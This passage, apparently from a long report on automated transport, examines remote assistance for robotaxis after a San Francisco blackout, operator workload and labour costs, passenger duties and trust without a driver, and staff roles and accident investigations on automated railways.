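Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars in a region-wide outage now "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo says it has also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a form of triage. It would not tell the city how many remote staff it has per vehicle in operation or when it would have the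 capacity to respond faster.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

For the short periods when continuous watching makes sense, a company needs to know how many vehicles one person can handle. Estimates have ranged from 2 to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to earlier experiments that mixed watching with intervening. Someone who must stop watching for two minutes to help one vehicle can follow fewer vehicles than someone who only watches.

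In that study, the control-room experiment with the 13-second average response, 24 participants only watched and left any intervention to a separate operator. They understood the scene best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance.

People with only three cars did worse in a different way, often misreading a situation as needing help and handing over cars that would have been fine. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell tested a timer showing how long a car had been stationary, with an alert after ten seconds. The alert reduced needless interventions, probably because it gave people a reason to wait before worrying about a car at a red light. However, Coventry University reports that the operators found too many messages distracting.

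On a roster of three people with six cars each, everyone is within the best range. If one takes a break, the other two have nine each, which they can handle briefly. The experiment doesn't show how people would do over a full shift, or with real cars that go for weeks without a serious problem.

Waymo's 17 to 23 moving cars per agent cannot be compared directly with a limit of seven, because the two figures are for different jobs. Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests, so the queue of requests limits how many cars each agent can support.

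### What the labour costs

In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built cost models of an ordinary taxi service and a robotaxi service from the ground up. They rode in commercial robotaxis, interviewed 27 experts and studied company documents to work out which frontline jobs a robotaxi service needs. They also collected data from existing taxi companies for the comparison, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

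Labour remained a significant cost for robotaxis, but they still cost less to operate than taxis. If work moved from taxis to robotaxis, frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, and wages would shift upwards.

This range comes from a model rather than a count of jobs already lost, and it depends on several assumptions. It covers frontline work, not engineers or office staff. It also assumes that robotaxis replace taxis, but a cheaper service might attract new passengers and need more workers. Whether robotaxis can compete depended most on how much of the time the cars were in use and how far they drove in a year.

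Kaplan and colleagues found that costs are very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. This is because going from 5 vehicles per worker to 10 saves a tenth of a worker per vehicle, while going from 40 to 80 saves only an eightieth.

At Waymo's scale, cutting the remote assistance team further would save little. Suppose an agent costs $40 an hour including overheads. At 34 rides per agent-hour, that is $1.18 a ride. Halving the team would save 59 cents a ride, and doubling it would add $1.18. The real figure is probably lower, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Kaplan and colleagues advise companies to weigh such small savings against the effects on passengers and workers. After the blackout, companies could also consider the effects on people stuck behind a stopped car.

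### Preparing for the next surge

A company can bring in more people, answer the most important requests first, reduce the number of requests or take cars off the road. The table applies each option to the invented fleet of 1,000 cars that send five requests an hour to 25 agents.

| Option | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | 59 extra agents could just keep up | They have to start within minutes |
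| Triage | If 5% of requests are urgent, about 4 agents can handle those | Everyone else waits longer |
| Fewer requests | At 1.2 requests per car an hour, the average wait is under 3 seconds | Cars proceed without a human check |
| Fleet-wide stop | New requests dry up as cars park | Passengers are stranded, and cars need somewhere to park |

Most critics of Waymo want **reserve staff**. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a workforce that can expand in an emergency. But in the example, 350 cars are stuck after eight minutes, so anyone who has to drive to the office will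 arrive too late. A better reserve is staff who are already in the building, certified to answer requests, and doing work that can wait, such as reviewing old answers for mistakes.

The company also needs enough people on the street. If each of San Francisco's 63 retrievals took 45 minutes, the work would total 47 hours, and finishing it within three hours would take 16 crews. Gridlock would slow the crews down. Participants at the hearing discussed using workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. This could provide more people nearby, but they would need training before moving a car in traffic.

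Triage doesn't increase the number of requests answered, but it would have mattered most for the ambulance. A car in front of a fire engine should go to the head of the queue, followed by any car that is blocking several others. To rank cars this way, the software has to treat them as a connected traffic jam. Smith thinks the industry's approach of handling each car independently makes this difficult.

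**Fewer requests** is the most effective option in the example and the one Waymo has emphasised, but it means that a car crosses a dark junction without an agent's confirmation, among human drivers who may not stop. Waymo should be able to tell from its logs how often agents answered "no" to these requests. If they almost never did, the check added little except delay. If they refused one in fifty, dropping it would make the cars significantly less safe, and it would make more sense to slow them or route them around the area.

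A fleet-wide stop works only if it comes early and in stages. Waymo directed its cars to park and then returned them to depots in waves, which avoids clogging the streets and overwhelming the agents again. It could park empty cars first. They account for nearly half of Waymo's miles in California, so this could remove a large share of the requests to agents without stranding passengers. The company could also refuse new bookings while trips in progress finish. Someone should set the threshold for these steps in advance, because managers still discussing PG&E's latest estimate will be tempted to wait.

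An earthquake would be harder to manage than the blackout. Koopman, who called the blackout "just a shot across the bow", thinks regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Roads might be blocked, depots damaged and mobile networks down across the city. Reserve agents and triage can't help a car that has no connection, and the car can't receive instructions sent to the whole fleet. Each car would need to recognise on its own that it has lost contact, and find a place to stop where an ambulance can get past.

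## Helping passengers and earning their trust

Besides driving, bus and taxi drivers let down ramps, answer questions, notice when somebody looks ill and discourage passengers from bothering each other. A machine, a remote worker or a field crew has to take over these duties when there is no driver, or passengers have to manage without them.

### The duties a driver leaves behind

Knightley and Avis (2024), of the British transport research company TRL, listed these duties in *Automated Passenger Services*, which they wrote for the UK Department for Transport. They reviewed published research and job adverts for drivers, and held two online discussions with 14 people from transport operators and from accessibility and safety organisations. They also interviewed 13 people, including some from carmakers, technology firms and government.

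They found 66 duties besides driving that drivers of buses, coaches and pre-booked taxis perform. In 25 of them the driver notices something, and in the other 41 the driver takes action. Knightley and Avis then rated how feasible it would be to cover each duty with no driver or attendant on board:

| Rating | Duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 | Taking fares, extending a wheelchair ramp |
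| Feasible with more work | 21 | Spotting someone who wants to board, deterring bad behaviour |
| Challenging | 15 | Recognising a medical emergency, securing a wheelchair, managing an evacuation |
| Not achievable at present | 6 | Listed below |

The six duties that they thought nobody could yet replace are:

- stopping people from boarding a full vehicle
- checking that everyone is steady before pulling away
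- making sure passengers get off at the stop they have paid for
- recognising trouble, such as a fire, a fight or a lost child, that means the vehicle needs to stop
- recognising when it would be unsafe to stop at a particular place
- helping passengers with crutches or other mobility aids to get in and out

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they acknowledge that other analysts might disagree. The ratings cover only technical feasibility, so replacing a duty rated easy could still be expensive or unpopular with passengers.

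The last group is less hopeless than its label suggests. Knightley and Avis propose announcing on a full bus that it will not leave until somebody gets off, though passengers could ignore this. They also propose using camera software to detect unsteady passengers, but it might misjudge someone with an unusual gait. They found no substitute for helping a person with crutches into a seat. They note that nobody stops people from boarding a full train or checks that they are steady before it leaves. A bus operator could skip those checks too, but a bus is more likely than a train to brake hard for a cyclist just after pulling away.

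Most of the difficult duties are important. Of the 21 that Knightley and Avis rated challenging or not achievable, 17 concern safety or physical access. Passengers can use an app to say they have crutches, but somebody still has to help them. About 24% of people in the UK report a disability, and 47% of those, or roughly one person in nine overall, have a mobility impairment.

### Three passengers with nobody on board

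How much a passenger benefits from help depends on how quickly it arrives. Suppose a remote worker answers a call within 30 seconds, an ambulance or the police arrive in 8 minutes, and the company's field crew arrives in 25. These times are invented, and real ones must vary a lot between cities and times of day.

| Passenger | Remote voice, after 30 seconds | Cameras | Field crew, after 25 minutes | Attendant, at once |
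|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Explains the equipment, holds the vehicle at the stop | Show whether the straps look fastened | Works the ramp and secures the chair | Does the same without the wait |
| Unconscious passenger | Tries to wake them, calls an ambulance | Show movement and perhaps breathing | Can wake a sleeper but is too late for a cardiac arrest | Can start first aid |
| Passenger harassed by another | Warns the offender, calls the police | Show staff what is happening and record evidence | Probably arrives after it is over | Can step in or move the victim |

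### Boarding with a wheelchair or a cane

A wheelchair user who orders an automated minibus first needs the ramp. Some buses already have automatic ramps, but these can break or fail to deploy properly, and they need a clear stretch of pavement. If a wheelie bin is in the way, a remote agent could prompt the vehicle to pull forward a few metres, much as an agent would suggest a path round an obstacle.

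Next, someone has to secure the wheelchair so that it doesn't slide when the vehicle brakes. Knightley and Avis consider a docking station with an automatic seat belt the most feasible replacement for a driver, but it is at an early stage of development. Until it is ready, a company could send a crew to both ends of the trip. The passenger would have to book ahead, while everyone else can order a ride on the spot, and would be stuck inside if the second crew was late.

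Passengers who cannot see well have different problems. Seredynski, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Benefits and Challenges of Integration of High-Capacity Autonomous Buses to Public Transport*, hid the driver of a full-length bus behind dark panels so that passengers believed it drove itself. The five passengers with visual impairments found touch screens unusable without tactile feedback or speech, and could not easily use a phone while holding a cane. They also feared that the bus would leave before they had got off, because a driver normally notices who needs more time. A door-hold button that passengers can find by touch would solve much of this without staff on board.

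### Falling ill or falling asleep

A conscious passenger can usually get help. Waymo's riders can contact remote staff through a screen in the car or call emergency services themselves, and Zoox puts an emergency call button above the seats. In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in a Waymo. According to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, the car detected "unusual activity", and a remote worker called to check on her and contacted 911.

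A passenger who doesn't answer is much harder to help, because they could be asleep, drunk or dying, and a remote worker cannot shake them to find out. This problem dates back to Cruise's trials in San Francisco. Digital Trends' *robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes a letter in which city agencies complained that Cruise staff had called 911 three times in about two months for riders who turned out to be asleep.

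Emergency calls about sleeping robotaxi riders are so common in Austin that crews call them "sleepers". Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that the city recorded 99 in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, according to TTNews. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco has not released its own figure.

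Austin's dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. That is the right assumption, but it means sending crews to a lot of people who only need waking up.

The system may also be too slow for the few who are really ill. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A remote worker repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers and eventually called 911. When firefighters opened the door, the trip had been over for nearly an hour. Carlson and Lung do not say how much of that time passed before the call. Someone whose heart has stopped needs resuscitation within minutes. On a long trip, help could take even longer because staff may have no reason to check on a quiet passenger until the car arrives.

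A company could find out much sooner whether a passenger is asleep or having a medical emergency. On arrival, the car could turn up its lights and sound an alarm, and a remote worker could speak to the passenger within a minute. If the passenger doesn't respond and the camera doesn't clearly show breathing, the worker should call 911 immediately. If the passenger is breathing normally, the company could send its own crew, since one extra job every three days would be a small burden. That passenger could still have had a stroke or an overdose, so the worker would have to keep watching and call an ambulance if the crew couldn't come soon. Some carmakers already use radar to detect children left in parked cars, and in a dark cabin a similar sensor might detect breathing better than a camera.

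Cities currently pay for most of this. Bryant Walker Smith, who criticised the handling of requests after the San Francisco blackout, argues that companies have less reason to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. Even when an emergency crew arrives quickly, it may not know how to get into the car. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, wants all companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a car, opening its doors and contacting remote staff. He says firefighters on a four-minute response cannot look up which company's vehicle they are dealing with.

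### Harassment by another passenger

Most robotaxi passengers ride alone or with people they know, so harassment by a stranger is mainly a problem for shared shuttles and buses. A bus driver discourages it by being there. Knightley and Avis mention visible cameras, announcements and life-size pictures of attendants as replacements, but warn that passengers may stop taking these seriously if nothing happens to people who misbehave.

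Once harassment starts, the victim has to ask for help in front of the harasser. An accessibility organisation suggested to Knightley and Avis that passengers might need a way to contact a help point without speaking aloud. A remote worker can then warn the harasser and call the police, but has to be careful about stopping the bus. The victim is trapped with the harasser if the doors stay shut, and may be no safer outside if they open on an empty road at night. It would often be better to continue to a busy stop and have the police meet the bus there.

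Remote staff can disable a car and call the police. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo did both over two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car. The same measures could help someone under attack. But staff can judge what is happening only if they can see or hear inside the vehicle, and many passengers would not want that on an ordinary trip. One compromise is to let staff view the cabin when a passenger presses the help button or a sensor detects something unusual, and to tell passengers when staff are watching.

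In the experiment with the hidden bus driver, passengers thought that digital help would probably be enough during the day, but not for someone alone on a bus at night. Three more people then rode alone, one of them at night, and Seredynski and colleagues say these rides confirmed that view. Three people are too few to confirm it, but the concern is reasonable because staff in a control centre cannot physically step between two passengers. An operator with only a few attendants should probably put them on late buses first, or have them move between vehicles as staff do on some driverless railways.

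### Duties that fall to other passengers

Passengers and gig workers now do some of the small jobs that drivers used to do. When riders leave a door open, companies pay nearby gig workers to shut it. Waymo asks riders to report their own spills and charges $50 for cleaning, or $100 if the next passenger finds the mess first. This policy gives riders a reason to own up, but it also means that passengers sometimes have to check the seat for the previous rider's mess.

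Knightley and Avis question whether it is always fair to shift effort onto passengers in this way. An app that asks people to register their needs in advance is no use to someone without a smartphone. Automation also removes some of the driver's discretion. A bus driver may let a drunk person who can't pay get on because leaving them at the roadside would be more dangerous, but a service that opens its doors only to people who have paid would leave them there.

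### Trust, acceptance and feeling safe

Surveys often use "trust" to cover trust itself, acceptance and feeling safe. *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust as the attitude that something you depend on will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Acceptance is willingness to use the service. Feeling safe refers to how worried or comfortable someone is during the ride, whether about a crash or about other people.

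Trust, feeling safe and willingness to use a service do not always go together. The Swedish bus passengers described below trusted the bus but did not expect it to change how they travelled, because it would run no more often than the buses they already had. Someone on a slow shuttle may feel safe because of its low speed rather than because they trust the software. People may also rely on a driver they have little basis for trusting. Blind and partially sighted people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) described riding with unfamiliar drivers as "blind faith". One said that if you can't see the driver, the vehicle "might as well be driverless".

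A passenger can also trust one part of a trip and not another. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) used interviews with separate questions about hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off, and about safe driving and accurate navigation. Separate questions are better because a rider who trusts a car at junctions may still doubt that it will find the right entrance to a hospital.

### What passengers said after riding

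The most useful studies put people in a vehicle before asking their opinion. *What impressions do users have after a ride in an automated shuttle?* (Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports long interviews with 30 people who had just ridden a shuttle around a Berlin office campus at about 8 km/h. A steward on board openly supervised the shuttle and steered it around obstacles.

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) reported a later study on the same campus in *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*. They disguised the steward as someone taking minutes so that the 119 riders would feel that the shuttle was running by itself. An interviewer asked questions during the ride, and the riders filled in a questionnaire at the end.

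Both shuttles were small and slow. In *Automation as an enabler*, Johansson, Ekman and colleagues (2023) tested a full-length Volvo bus, which drove 22 people round a Swedish test course at up to about 35 km/h. Actors played the pedestrians, cyclists and passengers it encountered. The driver's seat was empty, but three test staff were on board. Seredynski and colleagues used the same model of bus for their hidden-driver experiment.

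| Study | Riders | Staff on board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019 | 30 | Visible steward | Six wanted a steward, a control room or an emergency button |
| Nordhoff and colleagues, 2020 | 119 | Disguised steward and an interviewer | Average worry on a scale of 1 to 6 was 1.7 for their own safety and 2.6 for other road users |
| Johansson and colleagues | 22 | Three test staff | Median ratings of 6 or 7 out of 7 on questions about trust |
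| Seredynski and colleagues | 51, plus 3 riding alone | Hidden driver | All but one were willing to use driverless buses, 43% saw a greater risk of crime, and 98% wanted to be able to contact a control centre |

Passengers on the full-length buses had more doubts about travelling without staff than about the driving. Most of Johansson's passengers liked the driving, and one praised the trip as boring. Passengers also asked who would help if someone became ill or the doors stuck, and whether people would feel secure at night. In the hidden-driver study, 69% thought emergencies would be harder to handle without a driver, while fewer than 4% of responses about the drawbacks of automation mentioned lower safety. The shuttle in the first Berlin study made a worse impression, with 15 of its 30 riders mentioning abrupt braking and 12 its inability to get round obstacles.

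The samples probably make the public look more trusting than it is. Many of the Berlin riders came from earlier research on car-sharing and electric vehicles, or from a group for people who wanted to try an automated vehicle. Johansson and colleagues chose frequent passengers who already liked public transport. In contrast, nearly all of the 41 participants in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) named lack of trust as an obstacle to using automated vehicles. Their most common worry was whether the vehicles would perform safely and reliably.

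None of these studies followed paying robotaxi passengers over months of ordinary trips. People who ride several times a week must have opinions about wrong pick-up points, missed calls and other passengers' rubbish that study participants could not form in 15 minutes on a test track.

### Do staff on board raise trust?

The steward was visible in the first Berlin study and disguised in the second. The studies also used different shuttles and asked different questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the steward's effect. Nor were riders in the second study alone, since they sat with two people who appeared calm.

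In the first study, six of the 30 people interviewed wanted supervision. Nordhoff and colleagues counted topics that came up in open interviews, so their count does not show that the other 24 would have been happy without it. Some of the six would have been satisfied with a control room or an emergency button. One rider disliked the idea of having no supervision but suggested that one person in a control room could look after ten shuttles.

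A direct test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could randomly assign riders to a shuttle with or without a visible attendant and keep everything else the same. Given how much answers varied in the second Berlin study, about 64 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on its six-point scale. That makes about 128 riders in total, only slightly more than the 119 in that study. The test should run both during the day and at night, since an attendant probably matters more at night.

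There is some evidence that people need staff less as they get used to automation. One rider in the first Berlin study thought a steward should be there "at the beginning" to explain the system and calm people's fears. Nordhoff and colleagues describe an earlier study by Eden and colleagues, in which four of 17 people had safety concerns before a shuttle ride because of news about a collision. The ride eased their concerns, but most of the 17 said they might worry more about larger buses at normal speeds with no steward. Drivers' trust in an automated car rose during a week of commuting in the Nottingham simulator.

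Passengers who trust the driving may still feel unsafe with other passengers. A hundred smooth trips can show a passenger that the bus drives well, but they show little about what a drunk stranger might do on the next one. If an operator removes its attendants once passengers trust the driving, some people may stop using the bus after dark. The operator should check evening ridership, and who has stopped travelling, before deciding that attendants are no longer needed.

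Participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* said they built up trust through experience and that small breaches could quickly undermine it. However, a failure that staff handle well may increase trust. Kasendar says the response to his nap made him even more likely to use Waymo.

### Can passengers trust too much?

People trust a vehicle too much when they expect more of it than it can do. At Level 2, this can cause a crash because the driver stops supervising. A robotaxi passenger has no driving to supervise, and can reasonably relax or fall asleep on city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

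Passengers may still expect too much in unusual situations. Nusca quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as saying that people get in expecting the technology to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. The Berlin interviews support his claim about what people expect, since most riders had idealised ideas of what the shuttle could do and found the real one disappointing. Many good rides may strengthen such expectations, although a disappointing one can correct them.

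Trusting an automated system too much could be dangerous in an emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead people to a meeting room and then staged a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide people badly. Similarly, passengers in a car filling with smoke might wait for instructions when they should get out. Operators should therefore make the manual door release obvious and tell passengers in advance when they can use it.

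Passengers may also trust the available help too much. Someone with chest pains might order a robotaxi because it is cheaper than an ambulance, and assume that a person is watching who could help. Waymo's David Margines argues that the company's cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi, whose driver may not know how to respond. That may be true while the passenger can speak, but if the passenger loses consciousness, a taxi driver can at least notice, pull over and shout for help.

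Not every passenger simply trusts the automation, though. On 28 of the 62 rides in the second Berlin study, passengers pressed the emergency stop button to see what would happen. The researchers had told them they could, so this doesn't predict how often paying passengers would do it. But a control centre should expect some passengers to press the button out of curiosity, particularly in the first weeks of a service.

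### What to tell passengers about human support

Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the limits of their technology and about the remote staff who can step in. He argues that people accept technology more readily when they understand what it can't do. Companies might object that some riders will be put off when they learn that the car sometimes needs a person to tell it which lane is open.

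*The More You Know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2020) gives Reimer's argument some experimental support. People in a driving simulator rated their trust in an automated car several times during a drive. Their trust dropped temporarily after a malfunction, except among those who had received clear information about the system beforehand. Participants sat in the driver's seat, so passengers might react differently. Disclosure also carries a risk, since in simulated drives run by Kaufman and colleagues, wrong explanations lowered people's confidence.

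The effect probably depends on what a company discloses. Since 98% of the passengers in the hidden-driver study said contact with a control centre was important, hearing that staff are available should reassure most people. A figure such as one request for help every few miles could alarm them, especially if they think the car nearly crashed each time. The company would need to explain that most requests are routine.

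If riders wrongly believe that someone is always watching over them, telling them the truth should lower their confidence in that protection. Hiding the truth would keep them comfortable only until they needed help.

Most passengers will find practical information more useful than a description of remote assistance. They need to know how to reach a person, how long an answer usually takes, when staff can see into the cabin, and what will happen if they fall asleep. A company could show this information to a random half of its new riders, then compare how many in each half understood these points, called for help and booked again. Repeat bookings alone would be a poor measure, because the information would be worth giving even if it only persuaded someone with chest pains to call an ambulance rather than use the service.

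## What driverless railways still use staff for

London's Victoria line has run automatic trains since 1968, and they still have a person in the cab. The first job eliminated was that of the guard, who worked the doors on older Underground trains, because a driver who no longer had to accelerate and brake could do that too. Later railways took the driver out of the cab, or off the train altogether. Automated railways provide the longest record of what happens to a driver's work when a machine does the driving.

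### Who does what at each grade

Railways rate automation on a scale from 0 to 4, called the grade of automation (GoA). The scale depends on two systems. Automatic train protection brakes a train that goes too fast or gets too close to another. Automatic train operation drives the train and stops it at the right point in a station. The table broadly follows the definitions in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) and *Correlation of Work Fatigue and Mental Workload in Train Drivers*.

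| Grade | Driving | Closing the doors | Watching the track | Handling a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver or guard | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver or guard | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 2 | Train | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 3 | Train | Attendant | Automatic systems | Attendant and control centre |
| GoA 4 | Train | Train | Automatic systems | Control centre, and staff who travel to the train |

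Staff still have to go out to a train that won't restart, although *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* describes even the emergency functions at GoA 4 as automated.

A GoA 2 train driver's role is much like that of a car driver using Level 2 automation. GoA 3 has no close equivalent on the road, because the attendant doesn't have to watch the track. A faulty train can usually stop and wait, so nobody has to take over within ten seconds.

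### The Victoria line: an operator who starts the train

At each station, a Victoria line operator opens and closes the doors, then presses two buttons to start the train, which drives itself to the next station. London Underground's *Train Operator job description* also includes fixing defects where possible and telling passengers about delays.

If a train stops in a tunnel, the operator has to find out why and talk to the control centre. If only the automatic driving has failed, the operator can drive at full line speed with automatic protection still on, which keeps delays short, as Rail Engineer explains. Without that protection, the speed limit on the Victoria line is 16 km/h.

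*Train departed with doors open, Warren Street, Victoria Line, London Underground* (2012), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how an operator's response to a trapped object went wrong in July 2011. The doors caught a bag strap at Oxford Circus, and a sensor in the door edge kept the train from leaving. Trapped objects were routine, and reopening the doors would probably have freed the strap. Instead, the operator used an override but released the button too soon. The train braked with its rear still in the platform and stood there for almost six minutes while he tried various switches.

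The operator then cut out a safety circuit and drove on manually. In the slowest manual mode, the operator should select full power and let the train limit its own speed, but he tried to control the speed himself and triggered the emergency brake three times. At Warren Street the doors on the other side opened, so the strap stayed trapped. He disabled the system that prevents a train from starting with its doors open, forgot to close them and set off. The train shut them automatically at 8 km/h, and he stopped it after 14 metres. No one was injured.

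The operator mainly struggled to diagnose a fault under pressure. He had learned about the override from a video and a leaflet, and the depot's simulator could not reproduce it until months after the incident. He had also failed a written test on faults in 2007, and a trainer had raised concerns about him in April 2011. The controllers did not know the trains' faults in detail and relied on what he told them. He did not ask for help, and London Underground expected operators to sort out defects themselves unless they did.

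Victoria line operators do not normally drive by hand with passengers on board. At the time of the incident, they had three days of training a year, one of which covered handling the train and its faults. London Underground responded by retraining all of them, including in manual driving on the simulator. Operators on the Jubilee line, which is also GoA 2, get more practice because they drive by hand at weekends, when the timetable is less intensive. When London Underground automated more lines, about 1,000 drivers took a four-day course on the new system, according to RailStaff.

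### The Docklands Light Railway: an attendant who can drive

Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway (DLR) normally drive themselves at GoA 3. An attendant, called a passenger service agent, closes the doors, checks tickets and helps passengers. In 2007 one agent pressed the door button while standing on the platform, and the train left without her, according to The Register's *Docklands train runs off without operator* (2007).

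A DLR train stops if it loses contact with the central computer. The agent then goes to the front, opens a control desk and waits for instructions. If automatic protection is working, the train brakes when the agent goes too fast or sets off before the route is ready. If the signalling has failed, the agent can drive only with a controller's permission, at up to 20 km/h and with little automatic protection.

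RAIB's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010) describes a derailment in this last mode on 10 March 2009. After repeated signalling failures that morning, a train carrying 80 passengers stopped before a junction. The controller should have locked the points, the movable rails at the junction, before letting the agent proceed. He assumed the train was already holding them in place, as another train had earlier in his shift. He had switched off the part of his display that would have shown it was not.

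The points moved as the agent set off. The agent drove past an unlit indicator, which meant stop, and did not notice that the points were set wrongly. When the controller saw the problem, he was on a call to another train and had to hang up and redial. The train derailed at about 10 km/h, without injuring anyone.

The agent had driven in that mode about once a day for a year, so lack of practice doesn't explain this derailment. But his training had concentrated on places where tracks divide, and this derailment happened where tracks join. Regular driving kept him familiar with the controls but did not guarantee that he would spot an unusual danger.

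Six weeks later, another agent was driving towards the same points. This time the controller had locked them, but the software released them because of a feature that nobody had explained to the control centre. The controller noticed and cut the power to the track from the control room, which stopped the train in time to prevent a derailment.

### Paris and Copenhagen: nobody needed on board

Paris metro line 14 opened without drivers in 1998, as did the Copenhagen metro in 2002. Controllers monitor the trains from a control centre and can speak to passengers over an intercom. Copenhagen also has stewards who move between trains and stations, checking tickets and helping people. GoA 4 trains can run without any staff on board, though some carry them.

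If a driverless train stops in a tunnel, controllers can reassure the passengers and try to restart it remotely. If that fails, someone has to reach the train and drive it from a normally locked control desk, or controllers cut the power so that staff can lead passengers out on foot. On the Docklands Light Railway, an agent is already on the train and could be at the controls in a minute or two. At the Jubilee line's peak frequency of 30 trains an hour, a ten-minute wait for staff would leave about five more trains waiting behind, so a railway without attendants still needs staff posted along the line.

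Those staff get no practice at manual driving during normal service. The railway has to schedule practice for them, in a depot or when few trains are running, or their skills will fade, as those of Level 3 drivers probably do.

### Do operators still watch the track?

The most detailed evidence on attention comes from a death on the Jubilee line. On 26 December 2023, a 72-year-old passenger with a high level of alcohol in his blood fell from a platform at Stratford. About five and a half minutes later, an automatic train hit him as it arrived. Three more trains then came in over him, as described in RAIB's *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025):

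| Arriving train | What the operator noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| First | A colleague and a bag on the platform | Train stopped normally |
| Second | A colleague on the platform | Train stopped normally |
| Third | What looked like an inflatable doll | Operator phoned control more than five minutes later |
| Fourth | A body | Operator froze, and the train stopped normally |

The third operator thought somebody would already have stopped the trains if a person were on the track. Control did not stop or warn other trains after the phone call, although the fourth train was still five minutes away. A station assistant found the passenger but was in shock and did not signal to that train.

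RAIB considered it no more than possible that automatic driving had reduced the first operator's attention. The operator of an automatic train does not have to look ahead to stop at the right place, as someone driving by hand does. In January 2024, RAIB watched 34 trains arrive at Stratford. Two operators were putting on coats, one was putting on a backpack and another stood by the cab door, away from the controls. A month later, RAIB saw nobody putting on coats or bags at Stratford or another terminus, perhaps because operators had heard about the investigation.

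Automation may not be solely to blame. In 2020 an operator driving by hand on the Bakerloo line also missed a passenger on the track, because they were concentrating on the platform and the stopping point. In a reconstruction at Stratford, an operator who knew a test object was there first saw it from 112 metres away but recognised it as a danger only at about 40 metres, the last point at which braking would have worked. Even an attentive operator might therefore have braked too late.

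Researchers could use the Jubilee line to test the effect of automation, because its operators drive by hand at weekends. They could film where the same operators look when they arrive at a terminus under manual and automatic control. They wouldn't have to wait for another accident, but they would need to compare trains at similarly busy times.

In its risk model, London Underground assumed that operators would see a fallen passenger 58% of the time. It predicted that a train would hit someone who had fallen from a Jubilee line platform about once every three years. In the three years to May 2024, this happened five times.

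In December 2025, the coroner sent Transport for London (TfL), the mayor and the government a warning about preventing future deaths, *Brian Mitchell* (Irvine, 2025). In reply, the rail minister called it "extremely serious" that three operators had failed to notice the passenger (Department for Transport, 2026). TfL (2026) stressed that RAIB had called automation a possible factor rather than a likely cause, and had not found that the first collision was probably avoidable. Both replies are consistent with the evidence, but TfL's does not explain why the later operators failed to act.

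RAIB recommended that London Underground study how having too little to do affects operators. RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2025) still listed the response as awaited that April. RAIB also recommended considering technology that detects people on the track and stops trains, which would help even when an attentive operator sees the danger too late.

### What fatigue studies have measured

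The review *Types, Risk Factors, Consequences, and Detection Methods of Train Driver Fatigue* cites research that found that train drivers' workload was too low even at GoA 1, where they still drive by hand. Moving to GoA 2 removes more of their activity and leaves them monitoring, the kind of task in which attention declines over time (the vigilance decrement).

*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Brandenburger and colleagues in which participants reported more fatigue under GoA 2 than under GoA 3, despite a lower workload. This suggests that a railway may tire its staff more by keeping them on to monitor the train than by giving them a different job. However, reported fatigue does not show how many hazards they would miss.

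Bosch and colleagues tried to measure fatigue directly in 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real railway. The drivers made one trip, spent an hour on a tiring memory task, then drove again. Their heart rhythm and breathing changed as expected in both settings, but brain activity, blinking and driving behaviour showed no clear pattern. Because the memory task caused the fatigue, the study is better evidence of which sensors work than of how tiring automatic trains are.

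Many cabs have a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly to show they are awake. Bosch and colleagues cite research showing that drivers learn to press it out of habit even when their attention has faded.

### Disputes over removing staff

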